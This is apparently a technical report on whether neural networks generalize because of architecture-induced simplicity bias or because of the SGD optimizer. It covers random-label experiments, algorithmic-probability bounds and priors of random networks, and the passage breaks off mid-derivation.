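# Do neural networks generalize because of their architecture or their optimizer? Simplicity bias and the claim that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler

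## The puzzle of generalization and the terms of the dispute

A machine learning model generalizes when it gives correct answers on data that played no part in its training. Neural networks generalize well on many practical tasks, and researchers disagree about why. These networks usually have far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so they can reproduce almost any set of answers, sensible or not. By the usual statistical reasoning, a model with so much freedom should predict badly. One explanation is that the network's architecture makes most parameter settings compute simple functions, so almost any way of finding a setting that fits the data would give good predictions. A competing explanation is that the training procedure finds unusually good settings out of the many available.

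A network passes its input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a number called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The architecture is the number of layers, their width, and the pattern of connections, all of which stay fixed during training. Researchers train the network on examples with known answers, called the training set, and then measure its accuracy on separate examples, called the test set.

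The loss L measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers. Gradient descent starts from random parameters θ and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that lowers L fastest: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old). The learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, and the number of examples is the batch size. Many different parameter settings can give zero error on the training set. Networks with such settings are "fitting networks" in this report, though researchers often call them "interpolating". An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method return one fitting function rather than another. Every method needs one because the training examples don't determine the answers on new inputs.

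### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the puzzle its present form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Then they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again, with the same learning rate and other SGD settings. Training took only modestly longer, even though nothing connects a random label to its image. The figures below come from runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

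| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

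With ten classes, blind guessing gives 10%.

Classical learning theory uses capacity, roughly the variety of labelings that a class of models can fit, to guarantee generalization. If the class cannot fit arbitrary labels, a good fit on a large training set is evidence of a real pattern. Here the class can fit noise, so capacity provides no useful guarantee. Capacity alone also cannot explain why the Inception network's test accuracy is 86% in one run and 10% in the other, since the class is the same in both runs.

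SGD itself fitted the random labels, so the class of functions it can reach is not small. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this point in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* against the proposal that SGD reaches only a small, low-capacity part of what the architecture can express. Explicit penalties and data augmentation do not supply the missing explanation either. Using both raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 86% to 89.05%, which is useful but small compared with the difference between 10% and 86%.

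So something must favour functions that generalize well among those that fit the training data, but the experiment does not show what it is. The third column of the table compares four networks that SGD trained to fit the same images perfectly, and they differ by up to 35 percentage points. This could be evidence for the role of architecture, but changing the architecture also changes the path that SGD takes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of the optimizer.

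Zhang and colleagues looked to the optimizer, using a linear model with more weights than training examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data. Every SGD step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of the training inputs. When those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits the labels, and it is the shortest weight vector that does. This preference comes from the training procedure rather than from the architecture or the loss, and the literature calls it an implicit bias of the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues did not think it explained much by itself. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the length of the minimal solution from about 220 to 390 and yet halved the test error.

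### From parameters to functions

Training changes a network's parameters, but generalization depends only on the function the network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the link between the two. The parameter-function map assigns to each parameter setting θ the input-output function f_θ that the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes θ but not f_θ. Some functions have vastly more settings than others, and this difference is what matters for the dispute.

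Three probabilities describe the consequences, and Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give all three in the form used here. The prior P(f) is the probability that a network computes f when its parameters are random and no training has taken place:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution of the random parameters, often a Gaussian, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The "prior" is a measurable property of random networks, not a description of anyone's beliefs.

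The posterior P_B(f|S) is the probability of f when one draws parameters at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training set S:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

The denominator P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S, which is the chance that a random network fits S. It is the same for every fitting function, so if one is a thousand times as probable as another before the data arrive, it is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

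The optimizer probability P_OPT(f|S), or P_SGD(f|S) when the optimizer is SGD, is the probability that training from random initial parameters ends at f:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[f_θ′ = f] p_OPT(θ′|θ, S) p(θ) dθ dθ′

where p_OPT(θ′|θ, S) is the probability that training on S takes the network from initial parameters θ to final parameters θ′. This quantity depends on everything in the training recipe, including when training stops. In most of their experiments Mingard and colleagues stopped at the end of the first pass through the data that left no training error.

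Guess and check is the most literal way to sample from the posterior. It guesses parameters at random until a guess fits S. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that one run is equivalent to one draw from the posterior. A run takes 1/P(S) guesses on average.

### A unit with two inputs

A single unit with two inputs is small enough to work all this out by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, it has no bias term, and its weights w1 and w2 are drawn independently from the same zero-centred Gaussian. It outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 is positive and 0 otherwise. The input 00 always gives 0, so each function can be written as its three outputs for 01, 10 and 11, in that order. These outputs are 1 when w2, w1 and w1 + w2, respectively, are positive.

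Both weights are positive with probability 1/4, which gives the function 111, and both are negative with probability 1/4, which gives 000. When the signs differ, the larger weight decides the output for 11, and by symmetry each of the four remaining cases has probability 1/8. The lists 001 and 110 cannot occur, because the sum of two weights with the same sign keeps that sign. If the training set S contains only the example "10 gives 1", it rules out every draw with negative w1, which is half of the total, and doubles the probability of each remaining function.

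| Function (outputs for 01, 10, 11) | Weights that compute it | Prior | Posterior | Gradient descent, stopped at first fit | Gradient descent, continued indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | both positive | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 011 | w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 010 | w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 000 | both negative | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
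| 100 | w1 negative, w2 positive, w1 larger in size | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | w1 negative, w2 positive, w2 larger in size | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the eight possible lists (010, 011, 110 and 111) agree with the example, so a learner with no inductive bias would give each of them a probability of 1/4. The unit gives 111 a probability of 1/2, even without an optimizer.

The last two columns follow from a short calculation with the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^−(w1x1+w2x2)) for an example whose answer is 1. On the input 10, w2 drops out of the loss, so gradient descent only increases w1. Suppose the learning rate is tiny and training stops as soon as the unit fits. Half of the runs start with positive w1, need no training, and reproduce the posterior exactly. The other half end with w1 barely above zero, where the sign of w2 decides between 111 and 010. If training instead continues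 indefinitely, w1 eventually exceeds any w2 in size, and 010 disappears. A large learning rate gives a result between these two, because it carries w1 further past zero before training stops. The function with the highest posterior probability keeps its probability of one half in every case, while the training procedure changes how the rest is divided. Large networks may not behave the same way, but the example shows that an optimizer can match the posterior on the most probable function and still differ widely from it on the others.

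### The rival claims

The architectural claim has two parts. The first is simplicity bias, which means that the prior gives simple functions, roughly those with a short description, far more probability than complex ones. The functions worth learning in practice also tend to be simple. The second is that training does not undo this bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that SGD samples close to uniformly from the region of parameter space that fits the training data. They cited differences of at most a few percent between SGD and plain gradient descent. They granted that a few percent can matter in applications, but said that their question was why such networks generalize at all. Mingard and colleagues found P_SGD(f|S) close to P_B(f|S) in the cases they sampled, and they describe the optimizer's contribution as a second-order effect.

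In terms of parameter space, the same idea is called the volume hypothesis and is usually credited to *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues. The hypothesis is that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more volume than those that do not. Alexander and colleagues spell out that "volume" here means posterior probability. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the target function as well as the network. In the two-input unit, random sampling finds the right function half the time if the truth is 111 but only a quarter of the time if the truth is 010, which is no better than a blind choice among the four lists. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) make the general point that generalizing well depends on the target as well as the training set, and they prefer to treat large volume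 as a consequence of simplicity bias.

On the other side, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes what was then the prevailing view, that the optimizer's implicit bias is a key factor in generalization. The argument is that many solutions fit the training data and most of them generalize badly, yet gradient-based training tends to find good ones. Theorems for simple models support this view. In logistic regression, for example, when a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent with small steps converges in direction to the boundary farthest from the nearest training points.

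Much of the disagreement is about how to measure "most". A network that can fit any labels can fit correct labels on the training images and wrong ones on the test images, so some functions fit the training data but generalize poorly. These functions vastly outnumber the ones that generalize well. That is compatible with the architectural claim, which is about how much volume each function occupies in parameter space.

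The natural test is to replace SGD with guess and check, which chooses uniformly at random among parameters that fit the training data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call this the "dumbest possible" learning rule because it ignores simplicity. If it generalizes, an optimizer cannot be the reason. If the prior explains most of generalization, test accuracy under guess and check should be close to that of SGD. If the optimizer is indispensable, accuracy should fall far below that, perhaps to chance. For results in between, the rise from chance to guess and check measures what the architecture contributes, and the further rise to SGD measures what the optimizer adds. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, refine the test by making networks wider or deeper. They attribute the effect of the change to architecture where random and SGD-trained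 networks respond alike, and to SGD where the responses differ. Mingard and colleagues require not only equal accuracy but also that the two procedures return the same individual functions with similar probabilities.

Guess and check takes an enormous amount of computation. With two classes and n training examples, a random function fits with probability 1/2^n, which for 32 examples is about one in 4.3 billion. Simplicity bias can improve the odds considerably, but the number of guesses needed still climbs steeply with every added example, making the method infeasible for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Researchers have therefore run the direct test only on very small training sets and have relied on approximations or theorems for larger ones. Their results conflict, and Pakman and colleagues suspect that the size of the training set is a large part of the reason.

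## Why random parameters should favour simple functions

The architectural claim requires simplicity bias, meaning that a network with random parameters computes simple functions far more often than complex ones. This is not obvious, since random parameters might instead produce each of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs about equally often. The main theoretical reason to expect the bias comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of its shortest description.

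### Short programs and probable outputs

The theory deals mostly with strings of 0s and 1s, but it covers functions too. If you list a function's possible inputs in numerical order and write down the output for each, the outputs form a string that represents the function. A function of four binary variables gives a string of 16 digits, and a function of seven gives 128.

The 21-character command *print "01" 500 times;* produces a string of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1. For a string that records 1,000 coin tosses, there is almost certainly no command much shorter than the string itself. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. It is small for the alternating string and close to 1,000 for the coin tosses. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are too few short programs to produce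 them all. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, switching from one universal language to another changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. That number is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* connects complexity with probability through the example of a monkey typing at random on a typewriter with M keys. The monkey types any particular string of 1,000 characters with probability 1/M^1000. If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types as a program, it outputs the alternating string with probability at least 1/M^21, because a 21-character program can print it. The probability of the coin-toss string barely increases.

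The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974 after earlier work by Ray Solomonoff, makes this precise. The setting is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, with coin tosses supplying the bits of the program. No valid program is the beginning of another, so a program of l bits comes up with probability 2^−l. The probability P(x) that the machine outputs x then satisfies

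2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c)

where c does not depend on x. The left side is easy, because the shortest program for x comes up with probability 2^−K(x) all by itself. The right side is harder. Many longer programs may also output x, and Levin showed that together they raise the probability by no more than a constant factor. Apart from that factor, a string with a complexity of 20 bits is 2^80 times as probable as one with 100 bits.

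### The argument for ordinary maps

A neural network is not a universal machine. It always finishes its calculation, and it cannot run arbitrary programs. K(x) is also uncomputable, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that applies to ordinary computable maps. Let g be such a map with 2^n possible inputs, and let P(x) be the fraction of inputs that produce the output x. For a network, an "input" in this sense is a whole parameter setting, and the "output" is the whole function that the network computes with it. The derivation has three steps:

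1. Run g on all 2^n inputs and list every output with its probability. The list may be astronomically long, but a short program that has g and n can produce it.
2. Give each output a binary codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable outputs. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, uses about 1 − log2 P(x) bits for x.
3. Describe x by the listing program followed by the codeword for x. The shortest description of x cannot be longer than this one.

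Therefore

K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + K(g) + K(n) + c

where K(g) and K(n) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the map and of n. An output that turns up once in a thousand draws has a codeword of about 11 bits, so it cannot be much more complex than 11 bits plus the description of the map. Conversely, if an output needs 100 bits and the last three terms come to 20, its probability is at most 2^−80.

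Only the upper bound in the coding theorem still holds for an ordinary map. The lower bound relied on the machine being able to run the shortest program for x, and an ordinary map may have no equivalent input.

### Estimating complexity by compression

To get a bound that they could test, Dingle and colleagues replaced K(x) with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression method, and absorbed the unknown terms into two constants:

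P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Their usual estimate comes from an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending a word as soon as the current run of digits has not occurred before. The Lempel-Ziv complexity is the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log2 of the string's length. The exception is a string of identical digits, whose complexity is log2 of its length. The table applies this to three functions of four binary inputs.

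| Function | String of outputs | Words (read forwards) | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0000000000000000 | special case | 4 |
| Copy the last input | 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 12 |
| No evident rule | 0110001011101001 | 0, 1, 10, 001, 0111, 0100, 1 | 28 |

The irregular string gets 28 bits, although it takes only 16 to write out. The measure ranks strings this short by regularity but does not give their true description length, which is one reason for the constant a.

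Dingle and colleagues set a by reasoning that the bound should fall to about 1/N_O at the highest complexity, where N_O is the number of possible outputs. With b at its default value of zero, this gives a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃. There are 2^16 functions of four binary inputs, so if 28 were the largest complexity among them, a would be 16/28, or about 0.57. The bound would then allow a probability of up to about 1/5 for "always 0", 1/116 for "copy the last input" and 1/65,536 for the irregular function. A small sample of outputs can give a better value of b.

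The bound worked well on maps unrelated to machine learning. One such map takes about 10^33 RNA sequences, each 55 letters long, to the roughly 10^13 shapes they fold into. Half of the sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes. With a = 0.32 from the formula and b = 3.2 from a sample, the bound closely followed the upper edge of the measured probabilities. Dingle and colleagues found the same pattern in models of the body clock, financial trading and plant growth.

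This bias towards simplicity does not mean that a random draw will usually be one of the very simplest outputs, because complex outputs are individually rare but much more numerous. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of outputs and halves the probability of each, every level of complexity has the same total probability. Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) derive this condition for equal probability across levels in *Beyond Typical Strings*. Drawing strings uniformly, by contrast, would give complex ones nearly every time.

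### Does a neural network meet the conditions?

The bound comes with five conditions on the map. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked them for neural networks in an appendix to their paper.

| Condition | Why the argument needs it | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: K(g) + K(n) is far below K(x) | Otherwise the details of the map can decide which outputs are probable | A short program can read the parameters, fill in the architecture and evaluate every input |
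| Redundant: many more inputs than outputs | Otherwise probabilities have little room to differ | Many parameter settings compute the same function |
| Large enough to avoid finite-size effects | In tiny systems the unknown constants matter most | Seven binary inputs already allow 2^128 functions |
| Nonlinear | A linear map cannot favour some outputs over others | The units apply nonlinear rules |
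| Well behaved: few pseudorandom outputs | Compression rates the digits of π as complex, although a short program prints them | No proof, but sampling found no function that was both probable and complex |

The simplicity condition applies only to the map from parameters to functions, so the parameters can be complex, as a typical list of random weights is. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the description of the map grows only with the logarithm of the number of binary inputs to the network. The string for a typical function doubles in length with each added input, so it soon becomes much longer than the description of the map.

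Dingle and colleagues showed how a map can fail this condition. They fixed a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each +1 or −1, multiplied it by binary vectors and replaced each number in the result with 0 or 1 according to its sign. The map was strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the probable outputs were no simpler than the others. Describing the matrix takes about 1,024 bits, far more than the 32 bits of an output. When they built matrices by repeatedly shifting a single row by one place, simplicity bias appeared only if that row was simple. The map resembles a network layer with fixed weights and varying data, whereas in the parameter-function map the weights vary and the architecture and list of data points are fixed.

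That list is simple when it contains every binary input in order, but not when it contains natural images. If x is a string of two-class labels for 1,000 particular photographs, it has at most about 1,000 bits of information, while the photographs, which are now part of the map, have far more. The derivation still holds, but it limits the complexity of the labels given the photographs, which compressing the string of labels does not measure.

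The evidence for good behaviour is also somewhat circular. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this condition perhaps the least understood of the five. They support it mainly by observing that no function was both probable and complex by the Lempel-Ziv measure, which is what the bound was supposed to predict. They add that nobody expects a network to predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator.

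### The bound does not establish bias

A map that gave every output the same probability would satisfy the bound, since the bound hardly falls below 1/N_O anywhere. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the argument therefore shows only what bias should look like if there is any. Even a simple map may have no bias. *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) discusses the rule x_next = μx(1 − x), with each value recorded as 1 if it is at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. When μ is close to 4, the resulting strings show no simplicity bias. For *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020), Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis randomly generated finite-state transducers, which are very limited computers with a fixed memory. Some had no bias, but all those that did were biased towards simple strings.

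A single unit is provably biased. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, considered a unit with n binary inputs, no bias term and random weights whose signs are equally likely to be positive or negative. They proved that the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1, because each of the 2^n ways to assign the signs gives a different number, whatever the sizes of the weights. For example, the two-input unit in the previous section outputs 1 for zero, one, two or three input combinations with probability 1/4 each.

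Only one function never outputs 1, so with seven inputs it has a probability of 1/128, against 1/2^128 if random weights spread evenly over all functions. A great many functions output 1 for about half of the input combinations, so each has a much smaller probability. Random weights therefore favour lopsided functions, which are simple on average, although a balanced function such as "copy the last input" can be simple too. Mingard and colleagues proved less for deeper networks. They showed that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, adding layers of ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero, strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

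### Simple functions that are rare

Since the bound is only an upper limit, a simple function can still be improbable or even impossible. The two-input unit cannot produce the outputs 110 for the inputs 01, 10 and 11, though the rule "exactly one input is 1" is very simple. Dingle and colleagues give a less extreme case for a unit with seven inputs. One function outputs 1 only for 1000000 and 0100000, and another only for 1000000 and 0111111. The two functions are about equally complex, but the second is much rarer. The input 0111111 shares digits with many others, so random weights seldom give it a different output from most inputs.

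Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, argue that low-complexity, low-probability outputs should be expected by default in computable maps. They took pairs of outputs from four maps and used only complexity to guess which output in each pair was more probable. When they generated the outputs from random inputs, the guesses were right 78% to 82% of the time. When every recorded output was equally likely to be drawn, accuracy ranged from 63% to 80%, and they think most of those figures are somewhat too high. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so complexity helps predict which output is more probable but leaves a good deal unexplained.

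The best reply is that simple but rare outputs have little probability even when taken together. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis start from the fact that one can describe an input p by giving its output x and then the position of p among all the inputs that produce x:

K(p) ≤ K(x) + log2(number of inputs that produce x) + c

There are 2^n P(x) inputs that produce x. If P(x) is Δ bits below the bound, meaning P(x) = 2^(−K(x)−Δ), the right side is n − Δ + c. Every input that produces x must then be compressible by about Δ bits, and only about one input in 2^Δ is. Outputs at least Δ bits below the bound therefore have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, this is 0.2%, ignoring the constant.

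So a random network will seldom compute a function whose probability is far below the bound. A particular target function can still be far below it, though. If the function behind the data is simple but the architecture rarely produces it, the prior makes it harder to learn.

Some such gaps are unavoidable. Valle Pérez and colleagues speculate that the prior of a neural network may approximate the distribution in the coding theorem, which would make networks close to an ideal general-purpose learner. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method of predicting sequences can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, we can construct a sequence by computing the method's prediction at each step and choosing a next digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never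 learns it.

### Constants, reference machines and compression

The unknown constants matter little for very complex objects but can be decisive for small ones. In the two-input unit, the coding step gives 3 bits to the function 111 and 4 bits to 010, although either string takes only three digits to write down. Describing the unit takes further bits, so the derivation rules out nothing here. The slope can also be far from its predicted value. Hamzi and Dingle fitted slopes of 0.27 to 0.37 to strings from a noisy version of their map, where theory suggested 1, and they suspect that too small a sample or the added noise is responsible. Over a 20-bit difference in complexity, a slope of 1 lowers the bound by a factor of about a million, and a slope of 0.3 by a factor of 64. Dingle, Camargo and Louis admit that the bound's success for small systems is perhaps surprising, and conjecture that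 it remains approximately true far outside the range where anyone can prove it.

The choice of programming language raises a related problem. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes it as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, because on finite data one could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity. Alaskandarani and Dingle answer that the choice matters only for outputs of low complexity, where the length of the program that translates between languages is comparable to K(x). But the architectural claim is about functions of low complexity, so I don't think this solves the problem.

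 In practice, researchers narrow the choice by settling on a compression measure and then checking whether sampled probabilities follow it.

The Lempel-Ziv value depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. In a scrambled order, "copy the last input bit" would look like noise. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order, and argue that any simple ordering makes a negligible difference. They also tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often changing one input bit changes the output. These measures correlated with one another and gave broadly similar results, though they picked up different regularities.

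Agreement between complexity measures can be misleading if nearly all the test strings are complex, as they are when strings are drawn uniformly at random. Erturk and colleagues developed a sampling method that covers every level of complexity equally, and used it to compare five measures, including the 1976 Lempel-Ziv algorithm. The measures differed on strings of low and intermediate complexity, which ordinary sampling almost never reaches but which matter most for simplicity bias. However, a faulty measure cannot explain the outputs that are simple but rare. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that a measure that misses a pattern gives a simple output a high complexity score, which would put the output above the bound, not below it.

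Mingard, Skalse and colleagues note that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, which affects it through a and b. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect some simplicity bias in almost any network, but it cannot explain why a convolutional network predicts image labels so much better than a fully connected one when both fit the training data perfectly. Such differences depend on each architecture's actual prior, which researchers have to measure.

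## What randomly initialized networks compute

The direct way to measure a prior is to draw a network's parameters at random many times and count how often each function appears. This works only if some functions appear more than once, so researchers have mostly used tiny networks with binary inputs.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) functions of seven inputs. Their largest run drew 10^10 sets of parameters. If every function were equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice would be less than one in 10^18. Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly, and the frequencies covered the whole range measurable with a sample of that size. Changing the distribution of the parameters had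 little effect on the overall frequency curve.

When they ranked the functions by frequency, the curve closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to the rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

The formula has no adjustable constants. Extending it to the last of the 2^128 functions gives the estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since the sample can show only about ten orders of magnitude. According to the formula, functions beyond a rank of roughly 100 million each come up less than once in 10^10 draws, so the experiment provides almost no direct evidence about them. The formula also implies that the top 100 million functions together have only about a fifth of the total probability. Most random networks would then compute a function that is individually very rare, even though the most probable function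 has a probability of about 1%.

The earlier finding that no function was both probable and complex by the Lempel-Ziv measure comes from a sample of 10^8 draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues left out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance gives an estimated probability of 10^−8 even if the function may be far rarer.

Counting is infeasible for larger networks, so researchers use the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. Each unit in such a network sums many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its sum is Gaussian. The outputs for any list of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, and the architecture affects this distribution only through a covariance K(x, y), which measures how closely the outputs for x and y tend to agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues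 tested this approximation on ten MNIST digits, using 10^7 random draws of a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. The frequencies of the labelings closely matched those from the NNGP.

They then applied the approximation to a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Across 250 random draws of the parameters, a labeling was less probable when more of the images had a differently labeled input nearby. This extends the evidence to a more realistic network, but the probabilities are approximate, and the experiment measures sensitivity to small changes in the input rather than compressibility.

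### Three meanings of "simple"

Papers on random networks use "simple" in three different senses. A function is compressible if a short program can reproduce its list of outputs. It has low entropy if nearly all its outputs are the same. If p is the fraction of inputs for which the function outputs 1, its entropy is

H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an evenly balanced one. Finally, a function has low sensitivity if changing one input seldom changes the output.

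Low sensitivity is closely related to low frequency. If we write the two binary values as −1 and +1, every binary function is a unique weighted sum of products of its inputs. For example, the majority of three inputs is ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3). The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, and high degrees correspond to high frequencies. The average number of single-input changes that alter the output equals the average degree of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients.

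The table shows how the three notions can disagree for functions of seven inputs.

| Function | Shortest description | Entropy | Single-input changes that alter the output (average, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | very short | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the last input | very short | 1 | 1 |
| Parity: 1 if the number of 1s is odd | very short | 1 | 7 |
| 1 for five randomly chosen input combinations, otherwise 0 | about 28 bits to specify the five | 0.24 | about 0.5 |
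| Coin toss for every output | about 128 bits | about 1 | about 3.5 |

Parity can be computed by a one-line program, but it has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any input bit changes its output. A function that is constant except on five arbitrary inputs takes longer to describe than parity, yet it has low entropy and low sensitivity.

### The bias towards lopsided functions

The theorem of Mingard and colleagues in the previous section applies to a randomly initialized single unit with n binary inputs and no bias term. If t is the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs 1, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. Each value's probability of 1/2^n is divided among all the functions with that t. This favours functions that give nearly every input the same output, because fewer functions share their values of t. With seven inputs, the "always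 0" function has a probability of 1/128, while the seven functions with t = 1 average 1/896 each.

The theorem also limits complexity, because a function with few 1s can be written as a logical formula that lists them. With n inputs and t 1s, the formula needs fewer than 2nt connectives, such as "and" and "or". The same holds for functions with few 0s, with t counting the 0s instead. A random unit with seven inputs therefore computes a function that needs fewer than 100 connectives at least 11% of the time. For a function chosen uniformly from all 2^128, Mingard and colleagues' approximation gives a chance of about 4 in a billion.

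Entropy explains only part of the bias, even for a single unit. Among the functions with t = 64, which all have maximum entropy, the seven most probable each copy one of the inputs. This further bias depends on the shape of the weight distribution and was weaker with uniform weights than with Gaussian ones. The distribution of t was the same in both cases, as the theorem requires.

Hidden layers strengthen the bias towards low entropy partly by letting the network express many more functions, nearly all of which output 1 for about half of the possible inputs. A single unit with seven binary inputs can produce at most 2^49 functions, whereas a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units can produce all 2^128. If t, the number of input patterns mapped to 1, remained uniformly distributed, "always 0" would still have a probability of 1/128, but the average probability of a function with t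 = 64 would drop to about 3 × 10^−40.

ReLU layers shift the distribution of t away from uniform and towards its extremes. Mingard and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks that have no bias terms, large enough bias terms, or enough layers. In their simulations, adding layers pushed the probabilities of "always 0" and "always 1" each towards one half, as did large bias terms. A very deep plain ReLU network with random parameters therefore almost always computes a constant function. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Luther and Seung suggesting that batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, makes constant functions less likely.

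The result for a single unit also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If they are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the weighted sum. A unit without a bias term then outputs 1 for exactly half of the inputs, so the bias towards low entropy disappears. It returns when the network has several ReLU layers or sufficiently large bias terms. Mingard and colleagues regard its absence as a special case caused by symmetry.

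### How far the same label extends

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a theorem about the sensitivity of very wide, random ReLU networks that classify strings of n bits into two classes. They measured sensitivity by how many bits of a given string must change before the network gives it a different label.

A single input bit has little influence on the output of a wide random network. Suppose the input has n bits, and the output is scaled so that its typical size is 1 and its sign gives the label. Flipping one bit then changes the output by a random amount with variance of at most about 4/n. If successive changes were independent, h random flips would produce a variance of 4h/n, which reaches 1 after n/4 flips. The label is likely to switch only at that point, when the total change is about as large as the output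 itself. This estimate is heuristic, but De Palma and colleagues proved that the required number of flips grows in proportion to n, and their simulations gave about n/3.

Choosing the most effective bits gets there much sooner. The largest of n independent Gaussian changes is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the best single flip moves the output by about √(8 ln n / n). About √(n / (8 ln n)) such flips are enough to change the label. The exact calculation replaces the 8 with 2π, and the average distance to the nearest differently labeled string is then at least

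√(n / (2π ln n))

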